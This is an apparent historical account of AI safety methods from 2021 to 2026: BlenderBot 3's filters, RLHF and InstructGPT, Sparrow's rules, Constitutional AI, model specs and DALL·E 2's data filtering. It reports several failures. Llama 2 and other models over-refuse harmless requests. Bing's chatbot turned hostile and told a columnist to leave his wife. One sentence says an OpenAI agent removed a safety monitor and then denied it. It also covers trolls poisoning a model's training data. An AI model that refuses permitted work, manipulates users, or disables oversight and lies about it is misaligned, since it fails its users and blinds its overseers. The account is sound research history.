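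The developers had trained safety into BlenderBot 2, but for BlenderBot 3 they returned to a separate classifier. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) wrote that their evaluations indicated this approach was safer and no less engaging. They trained the classifier partly on the provocative conversations that Facebook had collected in 2020. The system also used a list of suspicious words, and it had prepared messages for self-harm and medical subjects such as Covid-19. If any check flagged the user's message or the reply, the system changed the subject.

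The system needed its safety filters. Before the launch, the developers tested the model without them and checked its replies with a classifier, a word list and Perspective API. In unsafe adversarial conversations, 27.8% of its replies triggered at least one of these tools, compared with 16.1% for the original BlenderBot. The new model had lower rates than the original in the three easier settings, such as 1.1% against 2.8% after safe messages. Meta published the weights of two smaller versions and gave researchers access to the largest on request, so other people could run the models without the filters.

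Within three days of the launch, Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that BlenderBot 3 had repeated stereotypes about Jewish people and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Information Age reported that it had claimed Donald Trump was still president. Safety classifiers are poorly suited to catching calmly worded factual errors like this one. BlenderBot 3 relied on search results for current events, and its developers knew that it could copy outdated ones.

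Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies "painful" to see but defended the public test as necessary to build robust systems. She also pointed to a warning in the original announcement that the bot could make rude or offensive comments (Fortune, 2022).

When Meta AI launched BlenderBot 3 in 2022, it reported that users had flagged 0.16% of replies as rude or inappropriate, or about 15 of the 9,197 replies in early tests. An update on 8 August gave a rate of 0.11% of 260,000 replies, or nearly 300. These figures probably undercount offensive replies, because only a quarter of participants had given any feedback, and users who ignore an offensive reply or enjoy provoking one don't flag it.

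*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), a later study by the same group, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. Users had flagged about 0.1% of the replies as inappropriate, but crowdworkers who read a sample put the figure at 1.1%, or roughly 30,000 replies in total.

The crowdworkers also rated 46% of the flagged replies as good, so at most about 1,200 of the 2,272 replies flagged as inappropriate were bad in any way. The users' flags therefore had a recall of no more than about 4%. Meta's launch figures were a poor measure of how often the system gave offence, although they were accurate counts of complaints.

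BlenderBot gave inappropriate replies more often in adversarial conversations, which the researchers defined as those in which the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of messages. About a quarter of conversations met this definition. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of BlenderBot's replies inappropriate in these conversations, compared with 0.59% in the others. The rates for users' messages were higher, at 23% and 4.8% respectively.

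Conversations had about 12 replies each. At these rates, if inappropriate replies were spread evenly, about one in 15 ordinary conversations and more than one in four adversarial conversations would contain at least one inappropriate reply. The true shares are probably lower because such replies tend to cluster.

### Learning from users without learning abuse

Meta planned to improve BlenderBot 3 with its users' messages and feedback, which created a risk that people would teach it to be abusive. The developers therefore retrained it in batches instead of letting it learn during conversations. They also tested ways to exclude malicious users, whom they called trolls.

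In an experiment that Shuster and colleagues summarise, a model trained on data from helpful users had an error rate of 4%. When half the users were trolls, the rate rose to 31%. Checking each message separately and removing the suspicious ones reduced it to 19%. The best method also considered all of a user's messages together, which lowered it to 12%. It did this because trolls tend to repeat their behaviour.

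The 2023 study applied some of these lessons to the real conversations. Xu and colleagues used the users' feedback and crowdworkers' ratings to train a model to judge replies, then fine-tuned BlenderBot 3 to make good replies more probable and bad ones less probable. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, up from 85.3%, and the new version also gave safer replies in difficult conversations. Most of the bad replies in the original data had been nonsensical, off-topic or inattentive to the user's last message, so the overall gain mainly reflects better conversation.

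## Fine-tuning on human judgements, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 2021 to 2023

BlenderBot 3 and LaMDA both relied on a check of each finished reply. Between 2021 and 2023, developers relied more on training the generator itself, fine-tuning it on answers people judged to be good. OpenAI first used 80 written answers and later tens of thousands of rankings. The resulting models followed instructions, including harmful ones, much better than GPT-3 did, so developers began to train refusal as a separate goal. In March 2023, OpenAI reported far fewer harmful answers from GPT-4, but some models that year also refused harmless requests that contained alarming words.

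### Eighty written answers

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, OpenAI researchers Solaiman and Dennison (2021) tested how little data it takes to change GPT-3's behaviour. They chose eight sensitive subjects and wrote a position on each. For example, the model should not diagnose illness or prescribe treatment, and it should stay nonpartisan on politics unless human rights or the law were at stake. They drew the positions from American law and international human rights law and did not present them as universal.

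They then wrote 80 questions. Seventy were about broad topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten covered subjects the model had handled badly in early tests, such as what makes a person beautiful. A professional writer answered each one in 40 to 340 words, so the whole dataset contained at most about 27,000 words, compared with the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3.

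Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned control models on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia to check whether good prose alone could make a model politer. They asked every model 40 new questions, generated three answers to each, and scored the answers with Perspective API. Three people also rated how well each answer matched the intended position, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced it.

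The largest base model had the highest average toxicity score of all the models, but the lowest after fine-tuning on the 80 answers. The control models fell in between. Human ratings also improved, most for the largest models. The fine-tuned GPT-3 stayed within 1% of the original's accuracy on 12 of 18 capability tests and within 3% on the rest.

Only six of the 40 test questions resembled anything in the 80 answers, so the models had learned more than a few set replies. Solaiman and Dennison suspected the models were drawing on similar text in GPT-3's original training data. If so, the method would work less well for cultures that are rare in that data. They also thought the method could make GPT-3 support nearly any position, so the human ratings show that it can instil chosen values but not whether those values are good.

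Some biases changed instead of disappearing. When the researchers counted the words that models most often used to describe groups, the words for women had shifted from slurs and body parts to personality traits, but they now included "tomboy". The largest fine-tuned model no longer associated Muslims with Islamism, while some smaller ones still associated them with terrorism. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of the values in GPT-3's output, welcomed the human involvement but noted that it makes the process costly and that the outcome depends on the values of the engineers, writers and evaluators.

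### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A written answer shows a model what to imitate, but not which of its own answers are bad. OpenAI's next method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), used comparisons as well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

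1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a separate preference model to predict these rankings.
3. The fine-tuned GPT-3 answered 31,000 further prompts. The preference model scored each answer, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted GPT-3's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

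The preference model assigns a number, *r*, to an answer. Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, and minimised the average of

loss = −log σ(*r*(better answer) − *r*(worse answer))

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a contractor will prefer the first answer. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The loss is small when the preference model confidently puts the pair in the right order and large when it confidently gets the order wrong.

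Since the preference model is only an approximation of human judgement, a generator that chases its score without limit will find strange answers that score well and that nobody likes. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model they had at the end of step 1:

reward = *r*(answer) − β × log(p_new(answer) / p_old(answer))

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the current model and the earlier one assign to the answer, and β was 0.02. If the current model makes each token of a 100-token answer twice as probable as the earlier model did, the logarithm is about 69 and the penalty about 1.4. The change is worthwhile only if the answer outscores the alternatives by enough that contractors would prefer it about four times in five.

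Early versions did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into step 3. The final training run took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

### What InstructGPT changed

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. People who had not produced any of the training data had similar preferences.

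InstructGPT also made up less information than GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the text supplied, it did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, human raters found gains that Ouyang and colleagues describe as small but significant, though the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

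The toxicity results depended on what the user asked for. The researchers used prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* under three conditions:

| Instruction before the prompt | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Continue respectfully | About 25% fewer toxic outputs |
| None | About the same |
| Produce toxic text | Much more toxic |

Human raters confirmed the first two results. RLHF had made GPT-3 more responsive to users' requests, whether for politeness or for insults, but had not removed its ability to produce abusive text.

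The researchers tested for bias by giving the models pairs of sentences that differed only in the group they described or in whether they fitted a stereotype, and measuring how strongly each model favoured one sentence over the other. InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3, and more biased when told to be respectful. That instruction seemed to make it more certain of its choices, whether or not they were stereotypical.

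The contractors' instructions also had unintended effects on the model. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came from telling contractors to reward humility about what one knows. They also specified whose judgement the model had learned. The contractors mostly lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, many of whom it had picked from a waiting list.

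### Why following instructions does not teach refusal

A model that learns to carry out requests in general will write both threatening letters and thank-you letters when asked, unless its training rewards it for treating the two requests differently. InstructGPT's training did little to reward this. The contractors who produced the training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they would usually have ranked an answer that declined a harmful request below one that fulfilled it. OpenAI reversed these priorities only in the final evaluation.

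Ouyang and colleagues called this perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. They had postponed refusals because whether a model should refuse depends on the setting. A company might want toxic text to train a classifier that detects toxicity, and a model cannot tell from the prompt alone how someone will use its output. They wanted refusals to be adjustable for each application, and they warned that a model trained to refuse might also start refusing innocuous requests.

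### Anthropic separates helpfulness from harmlessness

Anthropic made harmlessness a training goal in April 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai, Jones and colleagues, describes two sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked an assistant for help and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke the assistant and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the worse of the two. The core dataset contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

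Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A preference model trained on only one of them did worse than chance at picking the better reply by the other measure, as one would expect if the most helpful answer to a harmful request is also the most harmful. Preference models trained on both sets of data could learn when to favor each goal, and larger models did this better.

Helpfulness and harmlessness were still hard to balance. When training put too much weight on harmlessness, the assistant answered mildly sensitive questions by recommending professional help. Bai and colleagues attributed this partly to their method, in which crowdworkers always marked the worse reply. This taught the model what to avoid but gave it few examples of thoughtful answers to difficult requests, so evasion was the safest way to score well.

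### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind tried to make the human judgements more precise. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sparrow, a dialogue system with 70 billion parameters that could search Google and show evidence for its answers. Raters judged its replies against 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and a ban on financial advice, instead of being asked only whether a reply was harmful. Google had also written detailed safety objectives for LaMDA, but combined the resulting labels into a single safety score.

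In each test conversation, a participant received one rule and tried to make Sparrow break it. The researchers used the results to train a rule model, which takes a conversation and the text of a rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke it. A separate preference model predicted which reply people would like best. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward was the sum of the preference score and the average rule score, after both were put on the same scale.

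Asking about specific rules led to more consistent human judgements and a more accurate model. When two people judged the same conversation, their agreement was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for a general rule against harmful statements, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one harmless one, the rule model gave the offending conversation the higher score 85% of the time, against 77% for a general safety classifier trained on the same 377 or so conversations.

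When participants tried to get any kind of harmful statement, however, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that none of the specific harm rules covered. Glaese and colleagues wrote that the rules would need substantial expansion before any real-world use.

Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations, and according to DeepMind's announcement the original model had done so about three times as often. The figure isn't comparable with the 5% or so of unsafe replies from BlenderBot and LaMDA, because it is a share of whole conversations, each judged on only one rule. It is also an average across rules, and training did not help with the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice or legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being, and Sparrow often found web pages that supported a stereotype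 or medical advice.

To answer a user, Sparrow generated eight replies, four of them with evidence from a search, and the software chose the one with the highest combined score:

score = *e*^*R* / (*e*^*R* + *e*^*A*) × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

*R* is the reply's preference score, *A* the average preference score, and each *p* the estimated probability that the reply obeys one of the *n* rules. Because the formula averages over the rules, one violation lowers the score only slightly. With 23 rules, a reply that is certain to obey 22 and has a 1% chance of obeying the last loses 18% of its score. If its *R* is one point above *A*, it still scores 0.60 and beats an average reply that breaks no rule, which scores 0.50. This could not happen in LaMDA, which discarded any reply that scored below a safety threshold.

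Training Sparrow only on people's preferences made its answers more popular but also led it to break more rules, the same tension that Anthropic had found. Adding provocative conversations and the rule model to the training lowered the violation rate, and Sparrow's answers remained much more popular than the original model's.

Following the rules did not make Sparrow less biased overall. Bias was scored from 0, for a balanced model, to 1, for one that always gives the stereotypical answer. After reinforcement learning, Sparrow's score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on a test about gender and occupations, and from 0.05 to 0.10 on questions that the text did not give enough information to answer. Much of the second increase seems to have come from Sparrow saying "I don't know" less often, because when it guessed, it tended to guess the stereotype.

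### Constitutional AI

Applying Sparrow's rules still required people to judge thousands of conversations, many of them unpleasant. In December 2022 Anthropic replaced human judgements of harm with a model's. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which is based on 16 short written principles that the researchers called a constitution. A typical principle is to choose the reply that is less harmful or less unethical.

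The training had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered provocative prompts, usually badly. Software then prompted the model to criticise its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, and repeated this several times with different principles. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

The second stage resembled RLHF. The fine-tuned model produced two answers to each provocative prompt. The researchers then gave another model both answers, a principle, and a multiple-choice question about which answer was better. They compared the probabilities it assigned to the two options, as Schick and colleagues had done with "Yes" and "No", and used the result as the label. They trained a preference model on these labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as before.

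Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than Anthropic's earlier one at a similar level of helpfulness. It was also less evasive, because the researchers wanted it to explain its objections instead of changing the subject or giving a stock refusal. Too much training brought back a milder form of this evasiveness, with preachy replies and stock reassurances.

Anyone can read 16 principles, so the public can scrutinise this method more easily than one based on tens of thousands of comparisons, whose overall effect nobody can work out by reading them. Changing a principle is also cheaper than collecting new labels. However, the labelling model's own mistakes and biases enter the training unnoticed, and a short principle does not specify what "harmful" means in a particular case, so that depends on the labelling model. The researchers also chose the principles themselves, in what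 they admitted was a rather ad hoc way.

### From Galactica to GPT-4

Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica on 15 November 2022. It had trained the 120-billion-parameter model on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works, and presented it as a tool for summarising research and writing encyclopaedia articles. Users soon posted examples of the model generating fluent nonsense with scientific formatting, including an article on the history of bears in space. Some citations in the output did not exist. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days, though the weights remained available.

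Meta had tested Galactica and found it less toxic than comparable models, but toxicity tests do not detect false scientific claims. Meta also had not trained Galactica with RLHF to decline requests or admit ignorance.

Two weeks later, on 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had trained the system much as it had trained InstructGPT, but with conversations in which contractors played both the user and the assistant. Unlike InstructGPT, ChatGPT often declined harmful requests, and OpenAI used its moderation classifier as a second safeguard. OpenAI warned in the announcement that ChatGPT would sometimes respond to harmful instructions anyway. More than a million people signed up within five days. Users soon found ways around its refusals, as they did with later systems.

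Microsoft added a chat mode to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and later confirmed that it ran on GPT-4. In long conversations, the chatbot sometimes became hostile or emotional. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it tended to copy users' tone.

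On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60. The cap required no retraining and took effect at once. Facebook's researchers had measured in 2020 how the odds of an unsafe reply rose with each message, and the cap addressed that weakness. It also ended harmless long conversations, although Microsoft reported that most people found their answer within five questions.

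OpenAI published GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a system card, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. More than 50 outside experts had tested early versions. The card shows how an early version answered dangerous questions that the released version declined. It also describes an addition to RLHF that resembles Sparrow's rule model. GPT-4 itself classified each answer using a written rubric, for example as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style, or an answer containing disallowed content. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones.

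| Measure | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Answers to requests for disallowed content | 82% fewer than GPT-3.5 |
| Responses to sensitive requests, such as medical questions, that followed OpenAI's policy | 29% more than GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic outputs on *RealToxicityPrompts* | 0.73%, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5 |

These improvements are large, but the figures do not isolate the effect of the safety training, because GPT-4 also had a more capable base model and different training data. The first two figures are relative changes, which give little indication of how often GPT-4 failed. GPT-4 would have answered 3.6% of the forbidden requests if GPT-3.5 had answered 20%, and 9% if GPT-3.5 had answered 50%. OpenAI also chose the test requests itself.

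### Over-refusal

By 2023 the problem that OpenAI and Anthropic had foreseen, models refusing safe requests, was common enough to measure. *XSTest* (2023) tests for this with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a process in the programming language Python. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, did worst. With the instructions Meta originally supplied, the model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without those instructions, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. The prompts were designed to cause mistakes, so refusals would be much rarer in everyday use.

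*XSTest* attributes the refusals to excessive sensitivity to particular words. The same error led AI Dungeon's filter to flag an 8-year-old laptop, but here it occurred inside the model, so developers could not fix it by correcting a word list. With Meta's instructions, Llama 2 called questions about how to blow up a balloon or smash a ball not meaningful, but it answered them when the instructions were removed. Such instructions changed the models' behaviour, but no wording reliably made them safe enough without also making them refuse harmless requests.

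Over-refusal, in which a fine-tuned model refuses harmless requests, resembles a classifier's false positive, but developers cannot correct it by raising a threshold. They have to change the training data, the rewards or the instructions. Changing the instructions is the quickest option, and Meta took it in August 2023, when it recommended leaving out Llama 2's default instructions because they caused false refusals. OpenAI had already rewarded GPT-4 for answering harmless requests.

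OpenAI later published the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, including when they should refuse. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a version that was meant to cover every reason for refusing a user or developer and that explicitly embraced intellectual freedom. If the list of reasons is complete, users can point to a refusal for any other reason as a mistake. One of the Spec's examples is a request for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and a lecture on the ethics of tobacco counts as a violation.

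### From instructions for raters to public rulebooks

Each of these methods required someone to write down what a good answer was. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's contractors a few pages of guidance, which it published with the research paper. For the final evaluation, OpenAI told them to rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases, but to prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less safe and the stakes were low. In borderline cases, they were to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

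After ChatGPT's release, far more people had an interest in such guidance. In February 2023, amid complaints of political bias, OpenAI published part of its instructions to ChatGPT's reviewers, including a rule against favouring any political group. In May, Anthropic published the constitution for its assistant Claude. Some of its principles came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and Sparrow's rules. OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024.

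The Model Spec addresses the difficulty that led Ouyang and colleagues to postpone refusals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as having a few hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, and more defaults, which developers and users can change. A hard rule prohibits help with making a bomb, while a user who asks the model to insult them for fun can override the default against abuse. The right response can therefore vary with the application, as the InstructGPT researchers had wanted.

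The company also argues that even a clever model needs more than an instruction to be helpful and safe, because people disagree about what those words require and greater intelligence doesn't settle which trade-off is right. Without written rules, it argues, the public would have nothing definite to criticise, and the choice of what to refuse would in effect be left to the model.

Models do not automatically follow the rules in the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the Spec or accidentally teach the opposite, and that it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. With the March 2026 explanation, the company published a set of test scenarios for checking its models' behaviour against the Spec, and reported that compliance had improved over successive models.

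Anthropic has moved from short principles towards explanation. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) presents a long document explaining the company's intentions and the reasons for them. Anthropic uses the document directly in training, whereas OpenAI describes its Model Spec as written mainly for people. Anthropic hopes that giving reasons will help a model handle cases that no rule anticipates. But outsiders may find it harder to tell whether an answer is consistent with an explanation than whether it broke a rule.

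OpenAI moved in the same direction on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models whose actions have greater consequences need judgement for situations that their instructions do not address. The company reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that faithfulness is the foundation, and that it means understanding what people want instead of obeying their words literally. OpenAI dropped most of the rules about style and kept firm limits only where people need protection.

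The change may be smaller than it looks. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. Its main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a reader or a model how to handle hard cases. OpenAI again conceded that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Constantin notes that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

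Developers in several countries now publish model specs, and Microsoft released one in September 2026. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them. It proposed some and listed eight open problems.

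## Training-data filters and use rules in DALL·E 2, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 in April 2022. Like other image generators, it produced an image for every prompt that reached it, whereas a language model such as GPT-4 can learn to decline a request in words. OpenAI therefore removed violent and sexual images from the training data and set up separate checks on prompts and users. The data filter removed more images of women than of men, which OpenAI had to correct for. Google had similar models in 2022 but kept them private. In 2023 OpenAI loosened the data filter for DALL·E 3 and relied more on checking finished images.

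### The first filters, for GLIDE

OpenAI developed its filtering method in 2021 for the small, filtered version of GLIDE, whose training data came from several hundred million web images. To find the pictures of people, Nichol and colleagues labelled several thousand random pictures by hand. They then ran three sections of each picture through CLIP, which turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content, and trained a simple classifier on the averaged numbers. They set the threshold so that the classifier would miss fewer than 1% of the pictures of people.

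An earlier version, based on a CLIP model that processed pictures in less detail, missed some people who were in dim light or partly hidden. The final version missed nobody in a new sample of 1,024 pictures. That result is still compatible with misses in up to about 0.3% of all the pictures, or roughly a million in a collection this large.

Violent pictures were rarer, so random labelling would have found few. Nichol and colleagues used CLIP to search for words such as "weapon", collected a few hundred examples, and then repeatedly labelled the pictures the classifier was least certain about. A similar search found hardly any hate symbols, so they took pictures of the swastika and the Confederate flag from a search engine and trained a classifier on those two, expecting other symbols to remain in the data.

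The filtered GLIDE was also worse at drawing harmless symbols, such as the recycling symbol, probably because it had less training data. It could still edit pictures by filling in an erased area, which Nichol and colleagues thought people might misuse.

### Building the filters for DALL·E 2

DALL·E 2 had to be able to draw people, so its filters covered only graphic violence and sexual content. OpenAI described the procedure in a 2022 post:

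1. The developers wrote a definition of each category.
2. They collected a few hundred pictures for each, some that fitted the definition and some that did not.
3. They improved the classifiers with two kinds of active learning.
4. They ran the classifiers on the whole dataset of several hundred million captioned pictures, with a threshold set to miss as little as possible.

The first kind of active learning reduced false positives. The developers set the threshold low enough for the classifier to flag nearly every harmful picture, and people labelled the flagged pictures. Most were harmless, so the labels trained the classifier to make fewer false alarms, and the labellers saw less disturbing material. But nobody checked the unflagged pictures, so this step could not find harmful ones that the classifier had missed.

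The second kind of active learning looked for harmful pictures that the classifier had missed. The developers trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each time holding back a different part of the labelled data, and noted which harmful pictures the versions failed to recognise. Software then searched the unlabelled pictures for similar ones, and people labelled the results. With enough computing power, a round took minutes instead of hours or days.

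The finished filters removed 5% of the dataset, or at least ten million pictures. To measure the effect, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. When prompted for explicit or graphic content, the model trained on filtered data generally produced pictures that were less explicit and less graphic. OpenAI did not publish rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

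For "military protest", one of the test prompts, the filtered model almost never drew guns, according to a caption from the post that Bouchard (2022) quotes in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2*. A gun in a picture of soldiers is not graphic violence, so the filter had evidently also removed many ordinary news photographs.

### Fewer women in the data

The comparison also showed that filtering had the side effect of worsening a gender imbalance. When asked for "a ceo", the model trained on all the data drew more men than women, but the filtered model drew almost only men.

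OpenAI suspected two reasons why its filter for sexual content might remove more images of women than of men. The original data might show women in sexual contexts more often, even if it contained as many women as men. The classifiers used for filtering might also be biased, despite the developers' efforts to avoid this.

The developers checked the whole dataset by counting words in the captions. This provided a separate measure because the filters had analyzed only the images. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by only 6%.

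By these figures, if the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined total. A shift that small can hardly explain why women almost disappeared from pictures of chief executives. The filters may have removed a much larger share of women from some kinds of pictures than from others, and the guidance GLIDE used for following captions also exaggerated existing biases. An average over all captions therefore poorly predicts what a user will see for a particular prompt.

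Text filters had done similar damage to language about minorities. In *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), Vox described the image filter's effect as a choice between two harms to women. The developers had removed sexual content partly to protect women, but the resulting model showed fewer of them.

### Reweighting the remaining pictures

OpenAI's correction gives extra weight during training to the kinds of pictures that the filter removed most often. The post gives the example of a dataset with 100 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, from which a filter removes 50 of the cats and 75 of the dogs. The remaining data is two-thirds cats and one-third dogs, so a model trained on it would draw cats twice as often as dogs. Multiplying the training loss for each dog picture by 2 has the same effect as showing every dog picture twice, which restores the balance.

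In a real dataset, nobody has a complete list of the kinds of pictures that a filter affects. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the original dataset or the filtered one, using equal numbers from each. Its estimate determines the weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Pictures like it are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, and the weight corrects for this.

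The formula gives the same answer in the cats and dogs example. Dogs make up half of the original data and a third of the filtered data, so the classifier should give a dog a probability of 0.6, and its weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. For a cat, the probability is about 0.43 and the weight is 0.75, so a dog counts twice as much as a cat.

The classifier must not be too accurate. A perfect one would learn the filter's exact rule. Because every remaining picture has passed the filter, it would then give them all the same weight and correct nothing. To prevent this, OpenAI used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model. It could recognise broad kinds of pictures that the filter had made less common, but could not reliably predict the filter's decision on a single picture.

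The developers then fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE with these weights. Its pictures for the prompts that had revealed the problem became much more like those of the unfiltered model. In the weighted data, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" each differed from the original by about 1%, and most of the other words they checked also moved closer to their original frequency.

Reweighting only undoes the bias that the filter added. The original data already associated chief executives with men, and OpenAI treated that as a separate and harder problem. Reweighting also can't bring back the removed pictures, so the remaining pictures of women count for more but are no more varied.

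### Removing near-duplicates

The developers also had to stop the model from copying training pictures. Internal predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced them exactly, which raised questions about copyright and, where the pictures showed people, privacy. To find out how often this happened, the developers generated pictures for 50,000 training captions, sorted them by similarity to the originals, and inspected the closest matches by hand. They found a few hundred copies, a rate of less than 1%.

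Almost all the copied pictures were simple graphics, and all of them had many near-duplicates in the dataset. For example, the same drawing of a clock might appear many times, showing a different hour each time. The obvious remedy was to keep only one picture from each group of near-duplicates.

To find duplicates, the software sorted the pictures into 1,024 clusters and compared only those in the same cluster, because comparing every picture with every other would have required hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. On a sample of the data, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs and missed pairs split between clusters. Repeating the process with five different clusterings raised the figure to 97%. If the clusters were about equal in size, all five rounds together took roughly 200 times fewer comparisons than checking every pair.

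Removing duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter, about five times as much as the filters for violence and sex. The developers worried that this would make the model worse, since similar pictures of a clock showing different times might help it learn to distinguish times of day. But when they trained one model on all the data and another without the duplicates, human judges slightly preferred the second. When the developers repeated the copying test with 50,000 captions, the second model reproduced none of the matching training pictures, and a search of the entire dataset found no copies of other training pictures either.

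Finding zero copies in 50,000 is good evidence that copying would be rare in ordinary use, because the captions of training pictures are probably the prompts most likely to produce copies. The result is still compatible with a rate of up to about 6 in 100,000. The test also compared whole pictures, so it might have missed a copied logo or cartoon character in an otherwise new scene.

### Rules, checks and gradual access

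Filtering violence and nudity out of the training data could not prevent fake photographs of politicians, so OpenAI also set rules for use. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the content policy prohibited violent, adult and political images, among others. The ban on political images covered ballot boxes and protests, and the policy also prohibited images of diseases and their treatment. Filters rejected prompts and image uploads that seemed to break the rules, and software and people monitored use. When reviewers confirmed a violation, OpenAI closed the account.

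In February 2022, before the launch, 23 outside researchers looked for flaws in the system. One of their main recommendations was to admit only trusted users at first. Vox reported that OpenAI followed this advice and initially admitted about 400 people, including employees, board members, academics and artists, for non-commercial use. By 18 May, users had made more than 3 million pictures. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) announced that OpenAI would add up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list. A wider test version followed in July.

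OpenAI changed its rules about faces as access widened. It first asked users not to share realistic pictures that included faces. In June it allowed them to share realistic faces of people who did not exist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*. By July the service was rejecting uploads containing realistic faces, as well as attempts to depict celebrities and politicians.

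Some users found the rules too strict. The Intercept (2023) quotes one who asked whether OpenAI wanted a program "for creative professionals or for kindergartners". A ban on whole subjects is easy to enforce with a prompt filter, but it blocks a painting of a historical protest as well as propaganda.

Vox questioned the launch for the opposite reason. OpenAI already knew that DALL·E 2 produced stereotyped pictures, for example of lawyers and flight attendants, and Vox doubted that the need to learn more justified releasing it, even to a few people. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, replied that many problems are hard to predict without real users. He also acknowledged that some researchers were keen to release the system because competitors were catching up. Reports from early users helped OpenAI design and test its next change, which gives some support to Brundage's first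 point.

### Hidden words in the prompt

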